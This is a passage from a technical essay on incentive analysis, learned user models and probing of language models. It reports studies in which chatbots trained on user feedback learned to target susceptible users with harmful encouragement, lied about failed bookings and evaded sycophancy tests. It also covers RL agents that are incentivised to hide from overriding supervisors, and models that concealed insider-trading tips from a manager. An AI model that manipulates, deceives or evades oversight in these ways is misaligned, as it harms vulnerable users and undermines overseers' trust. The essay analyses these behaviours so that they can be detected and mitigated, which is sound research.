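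This is correct, but an inaccurate value can still lead to bad choices. Suppose the designers of the panda feed wrongly record that a user already loves pandas. Five panda posts then score 5, compared with 0.97 for cats, so the system shows pandas. If the user clicks on the first one, their opinion changes. The system had no incentive to change that opinion, but the result is the same as if it had.

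### Preference drift in simulation

To test the method on preferences, Farquhar and colleagues used a content-recommendation simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own inputs, such as a change in who uses a feed or what they like.

The simulation has ten types of user, ten types of article and 20 separate environments. Users who click become more loyal, which makes them more likely to appear again, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Small neural networks learn to predict what users will click on. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones. This selection favours networks whose users have become easier to predict.

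The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as an ordinary part of the environment. They changed only the score used to select networks, calculating it from imputed preferences instead of users' current ones. The fixed-state version used the initial preferences, the policy baseline simulated preferences under random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at each step.

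Across 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it marginally more. Accuracy was about the same as without the change, so worse recommendations are unlikely to explain the slower drift. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as the researchers intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

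They also tested context swapping, a method from Krueger and colleagues that keeps moving networks between environments so that a network is less likely to benefit from changes it caused. This only weakens the incentive, because networks eventually return to the same environments. At first, swapping slowed learning, and preferences drifted less. Later, it made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted more than they would have without it.

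Preferences in the simulation drifted even when recommendations were completely random, because people come to like what they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing them the same topics more often. Preferences are therefore unstable, so removing the incentive could not stop the drift. The researchers did not know which final preferences would be desirable, so they could not tell from the simulation whether slower drift was better for users.

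### Influence without an incentive

Carey defines a separate concept, the impact incentive, for this kind of influence. A system has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. A graph admits an impact incentive if the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even along separate paths. The panda feed with the wrong record therefore admits an impact incentive on opinion, but no instrumental control incentive.

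Designers can reduce such effects by penalising changes in the state, as Carroll and colleagues did with estimated preference shifts. But a penalty makes the state part of the objective, so the system has an incentive to keep it from changing. Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the worry is manipulation and users should remain free to develop new interests. He considers a penalty more appropriate when designers know where the state should stay, for example if they want a recommender to counteract extremist content from other people. Designers don't know this when a state is subtle.

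A penalty can be easier to estimate, however. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of the state under the system with its distribution under the baseline. If the state is observable, a randomised experiment can measure both distributions, so there is no need to estimate what any one person would have believed. But the comparison would miss changes that cancel out, such as equal numbers of users switching in each direction on a political question.

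### What designers still have to measure

With a path-specific objective, designers don't need to rank the hidden states or know which group is in a low mood. To hold mood fixed, they only need to keep each person in the same hidden group, so swapping the group labels does no harm.

Designers still need to know how the state affects the reward. In the panda example, someone had to know that later panda posts got more clicks because the user's opinion had changed. If those posts were better instead, their higher click rate should count in full. Telling these two explanations apart is the same problem as distinguishing Model A from Model B.

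Farquhar and colleagues list partial observation of psychological states as one of the difficulties. The system need not observe the state if its designers can, but when the state is a belief, possibly neither can. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulation because the program stored every user's preferences. Sahbane and Ward (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, later used path-specific objectives to remove incentives for deception, but tested them only in two simple games.

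Deciding which variables to include is also difficult. Armstrong and Gorman imagine a game that tries to sell weapons to new players by matching them with skilled opponents. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. A newcomer who loses to a player with a mace overrates it, and also starts to learn how to use one. Suppose designers treat the newcomer's rating of the weapons as delicate and hold it at its original value. The system then has to predict what a newcomer who has learned about maces, but still rates the two weapons equally, would buy.

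The records contain no player who has learned about maces without overrating them. If the prediction model attributes past purchases to players' ratings, it predicts that such a player would buy a longsword, and the fix works. If it attributes the purchases to what players have learned, it predicts a mace, and the system behaves as before. Both models fit the records perfectly. More data might include a few of these players, but they could be unusual, such as an artist who buys a mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist did.

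Designers could also treat knowledge of the game as delicate, but a commenter on the post points out that each further variable they hold fixed makes the system less able to achieve its original goal. Treating knowledge as delicate would also stop the system from getting credit for teaching players something useful.

Deciding which states count as delicate is also a moral choice. In the recommendation simulation, Farquhar and colleagues considered it acceptable for a system to build loyalty by serving users well, so the recommender kept its incentive to make people return. Someone worried about compulsive use would treat part of that loyalty as delicate, and would then have to separate habit from liking.

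## The model of the user that an AI system learns

Analysts drew all the diagrams so far and chose which of a user's states to include. A trained system learns from data which features of its users predict reward, and these may not appear in any analyst's diagram. How people really work, a designer's diagram of them, and the structure a trained system exploits can therefore all differ. A learned user model is whatever the system has learned to represent about its users, whether or not its designers intended it.

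*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) uses influence diagrams to describe what a learning algorithm optimises, and notes that this may differ from the true causal structure. It studies a supervisor who sometimes overrides a system's actions. Evolution strategies, which search for whatever policy earns the most reward, adapt to the overrides, so their diagram admits an incentive to avoid them, for instance by hiding from the supervisor. The Q-learning algorithm values each action as if the system could always take the best next action afterwards. It converges on the policy that would be optimal if nobody intervened, and its diagram admits no such incentive. The supervisor and the environment are the same in both cases, so a diagram of the environment alone would not show the difference.

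### A missing node

A designer's diagram can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Suppose a chatbot advises people who are tempted by a risky purchase, and its reward is the share of users who press a thumbs-up button. The chatbot can be candid or encouraging. A few users are susceptible: they approve of encouragement even when the purchase is a bad idea. The approval rates below are invented.

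| | Candid reply | Encouraging reply |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users (2%) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Other users (98%) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| All users | 0.694 | 0.214 |

The designers draw arrows from the topic of a message to the reply and the rating, and from the reply to the rating. Their diagram has no node for susceptibility, so they look only at the bottom row. Candid replies get much higher ratings there, and the designers conclude that an optimal system will be candid with everyone.

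But a message contains more than its topic. Suppose that susceptible users, and only they, mention that they always follow the chatbot's advice. A system that encourages these users and is candid with the rest has an approval rate of

$$0.98\times0.70+0.02\times0.90=0.704,$$

which is one more thumbs-up per 100 conversations than candour alone would get. The targeted policy is therefore optimal, and the designers have approved a system with a reason to learn it.

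Adding a susceptibility node, with arrows to the wording of the message and to the rating, exposes the problem. The new diagram admits a response incentive on susceptibility, meaning an optimal policy may change when susceptibility changes. It still admits no instrumental control incentive on susceptibility, because the reply doesn't change it. An analyst who added this node but checked only for control incentives would also approve the system.

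Real cues are less reliable than this one. If a share $p$ of the users who write a certain phrase are susceptible, encouraging them pays only if

$$0.9p+0.2(1-p)>0.4p+0.7(1-p),$$

that is, if $p$ is above one half. When only 2% of all users are susceptible, the phrase has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. It need not have anything to do with gullibility.

### Training on simulated user feedback

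In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of targeting in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, this chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, to simulate feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

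When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, agreed with extreme political views and encouraged users who wanted to steal or take drugs. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The user's action was therefore a mediator, and the chatbot learned to make it more likely by leaving out the drawbacks.

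The researchers then had the chatbot act as a therapist and made only some users susceptible. The chatbot was given notes implying that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on it and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Notes that call users gullible almost identify the susceptible ones outright, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues. Half of the users were susceptible. In one version, the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target susceptible users faster than it had from notes about gullibility, possibly because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible. In another version, both groups began with identical messages,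 so the chatbot had to tell them apart from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training set, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, although it improved scores on safety benchmarks. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. With this filtering, however, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

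Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores were the same as before training, probably because the tests rarely contain the cue that triggers the behaviour. A developer could look for the behaviour in conversations like those used for training, but outside evaluators usually don't have these.

The experiment is good evidence that training can lead a model to find a small group of susceptible users and exploit whatever identifies them. It cannot show how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward harm. They acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The same behaviours appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues ran experiments with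 real people and found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### What a robust system must have learned

A chatbot that relied on people's favourite colours to judge how gullible they are would do badly if gullible people stopped liking red. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that performs well after a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

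In a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility, a shift is an intervention that sets or transforms a variable without regard to the other variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. The system knows which shift has occurred but gets no further training. Suppose its policy is optimal after every possible shift to every variable in the environment. For almost all choices of the model's parameters, anyone who knows these policies and the utility function can work out the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects utility.

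The proof looks for the points at which the best decision changes. In the chatbot example, suppose that messages no longer contain a cue and that an unknown share $s$ of users are susceptible. If we could make a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of users susceptible and leave the rest as they were, the new share would be $q+(1-q)s$. An optimal chatbot switches to encouragement when this share reaches one half. If it switches at $q=0.375$, then

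$$0.375+0.625\,s=0.5,$$

so $s$ is 20%. The chatbot's decisions are enough to recover the proportion of susceptible users, even though nobody measured it. Richens and Everitt's proof recovers all the model's probabilities in a similar way.

If the system's expected utility is within $\delta$ of the best possible after each shift, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and it may lack some weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after these shifts.

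The theorem shows that a causal model can be recovered from the system's policy. This could be true even if no part of the network corresponds to any one variable, so the theorem doesn't establish that a sufficiently capable chatbot must contain variables for trust, mood and loneliness. The analyst also chooses the variables when defining the shifts. If no intervention can change belief without changing mood, nobody can test whether a system is robust to a change in belief alone.

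The distinctions the system has to make also depend on its reward. If lonely people without friends and lonely people without a partner respond to every reply the same way, a chatbot loses no reward by treating them alike. It might distinguish two groups that psychologists have no name for, because those groups rate replies differently.

The theorem also excludes influence on users, because it assumes that the decision does not change anything else in the environment that affects utility. A recommender that makes its users more interested in politics violates this assumption. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem can be extended to such cases. But *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal agent that considers only its immediate reward does not need to learn how its actions change the environment. The one-day feed in the habit example is such an agent, and could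 choose the best content without a model of habit.

### Reading user models out of language models

Researchers have therefore looked for user models inside the networks. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute of the user from the network's internal activations. If $x$ is the list of activations, a linear probe learns a list of weights $\theta$ and estimates the probability that the user is, say, an older adult by converting $\theta\cdot x$ into a number between 0 and 1.

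Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, probed LLaMa2Chat-13B for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Because they lacked real conversations labelled this way, they had language models write 13,900 conversations for users with assigned attributes. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time. They then built a dashboard that showed these estimates during a chat and let the user change them.

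The probes' accuracy does not establish that the model computes anything about the user. In an invented example, suppose that a probe identifies age correctly 95% of the time, that a classifier using only the words of the conversation manages 93%, and that the best possible prediction from the conversation is 97%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring how much of the available gap a probe closes:

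$$\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}=\frac{0.95-0.93}{0.97-0.93}=0.5.$$

With a floor of 60%, the same probe would close 95% of the gap. Garg also revisited four well-known probing studies, including one on user demographics, and found that the input text largely explains some of their results but not others. Without a floor for comparison, the accuracy of the dashboard probes can't show whether the model has a user model. Chen and colleagues argued that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers of the network. But deeper layers might just make the same information easier for a linear probe to extract.

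Changing the activations is a stronger test, because it can show whether the model's answers depend on them. Chen and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations while the model answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For example, they made it answer once as if for a man and once as if for a woman. GPT-4 then judged which answer was which, and was right on 93–100% of questions, depending on the attribute. When they set socioeconomic status to low in one case, the model answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

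These interventions used a second set of probes, which were slightly less accurate at reading attributes. The more accurate probes changed answers successfully on only 80–93% of questions. So the activations that make an attribute easiest to read are not necessarily the ones that most affect the model's answers.

In a study with 19 participants, the dashboard identified age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time after six turns. One man complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. This estimate was wrong, but it accurately predicted the chatbot's behaviour. For incentive analysis, predicting the system's behaviour matters more than being right about the user, because the system acts on its own estimate.

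### Probes trained on the model's own answers

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, study the model's estimate directly. They show a language model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, on topics such as education or trust in AI. A second copy of the model gets only the questions. The researchers compress the first copy's activations into a list of 128 numbers and insert it into the second copy. They train the compression so that the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The 128 numbers must then contain what the first copy inferred about the user, at least on the topics the questions cover.

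The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. Changing the compressed list altered Llama-3.1-8B's answer about the chosen attribute in 78% of cases. Comparable changes to the full activations altered it in 21%, and random changes in 13%. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its training used the same kind of multiple-choice question. The effect on refusals is more independent evidence. Changing what the model inferred about the user's intentions made it more or less willing to carry out the same harmful request.

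The interventions were imprecise, however. Changing one attribute changed answers about the other 12 in 37% of cases on average. Changing the inferred intention may also have changed the inferred age or interaction style, so the effect on refusals can't be attributed to intention alone. Eronen's objection to fat-handed interventions in psychology applies here too.

Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial cues, which were prompts that stated or strongly hinted at a fact about the user, failed on natural conversations. For Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on such conversations scored 0.70. A probe can therefore score very well in validation even if it detects only an explicit statement that real users seldom make.

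Probes can also track changes during a conversation. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses them to estimate, turn by turn, whether an attempt at persuasion is succeeding, which rhetorical strategy the persuader is using and what personality the listener has. Accurate probes alone wouldn't establish that a chatbot uses such estimates to choose its next argument, but if it does, they might help explain results like those of the persuasion experiments.

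The evidence that models use what probes detect is mixed. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that changing activations that correspond to a model's assumptions about its user reduces social sycophancy, but acknowledges that this result does not establish a unique internal state. The changes may act through an unidentified mediator, or the probes may have detected features of language that accompany the assumptions.

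*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that a model's internal beliefs only weakly affect its actions in games. The researchers changed a model's representation of its opponent's strategy, then tested whether its play moved closer to how it plays when the opponent really uses that strategy. In repeated games, this happened in about 70% of trials, while a change that pushed play in random directions might succeed in about 50%. A belief that a probe can read may therefore explain little of what a model does.

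### What the recipient knows

Another way to test for a user model is to change what the prompt says about the person and see whether the answer changes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) did this with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played Alpha, a trading system that has traded on a secret tip about a merger and is then asked whether it received non-public information before the announcement. Alpha's manager, Amy, knows nothing about the reason for the trade in one version of the prompt, but already knows about the tip in the other.

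Shkolnikov measured the probability each model assigned to the concealing answer before any answer was selected, so that a false answer produced by random sampling would not be counted as the model's preference. With no financial advantage in concealment, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

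The differences behind these averages depended heavily on how the question was worded. They were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively. If the models mainly responded to whether Amy could be misled, the framing should matter much less.

Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation. The prompt that describes Amy as informed repeats the fact the question is about, that Alpha learned of the merger before it was public. Repeating it could make the truthful answer more likely even if the model represented nothing about Amy's knowledge. A follow-up experiment on the wording of Amy's belief was inconclusive. A control prompt could repeat the fact without telling the model that Amy knows it.

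Shkolnikov also found that telling the models how to conceal the tip had much more effect than giving them a reason to conceal it. An explicit instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even without being given a tactic, the models could have learned one from their training data, so the experiment doesn't establish that either model had a deceptive objective of its own. It does support including the recipient's knowledge in a diagram of what influences the models' answers, though the strength of that influence is uncertain.

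### Which model to analyse

The strongest reason to analyse the learned user model is that it may contain distinctions the designers never considered. The chatbot that targeted people who liked red is an extreme case, because no psychologist would have included a liking for red in a diagram of susceptibility.

A learned model is also easier to experiment on than a person. Researchers can calculate how a language model's reply would have differed if one internal state had taken another value, by running the same conversation again and changing only that part of the network's activations. Nobody can rerun a person's week with one belief changed, which is why natural indirect effects and path-specific scores are so hard to estimate for real users.

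But the user model is also a latent state, so measuring it involves much of the same difficulty as measuring human psychology. Researchers can observe activations but must infer what they represent. Probes need labels, and the researchers who supply the labels also choose the categories. Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes do not include favourite colour, so their questions would not directly identify a system that targeted users by favourite colour. As with a wrong choice model, researchers might not notice the mistake, because the model could still fit the data well.

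Even exact knowledge of the learned model would not show how a system affects people, because that depends on their actual psychology. A chatbot may flatter someone because it wrongly classifies them as susceptible, and the flattery may have no effect. It may also make users dependent without representing dependence at all, if its reward covers only the current reply. The learned model is therefore a better guide than users' actual psychology to what a system will do, but an analyst also needs to know how users respond to determine which behaviour training will reward.

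Developers can test a system's behaviour for targeting without first identifying an internal state. They can take real conversations, change one detail about the user at a time, and check whether the advice becomes more harmful. This would have exposed the colour rule if someone had thought to vary colours. To find cues nobody has thought of, developers could search training conversations for user features that predict harmful replies, then change each feature to see whether it causes them.
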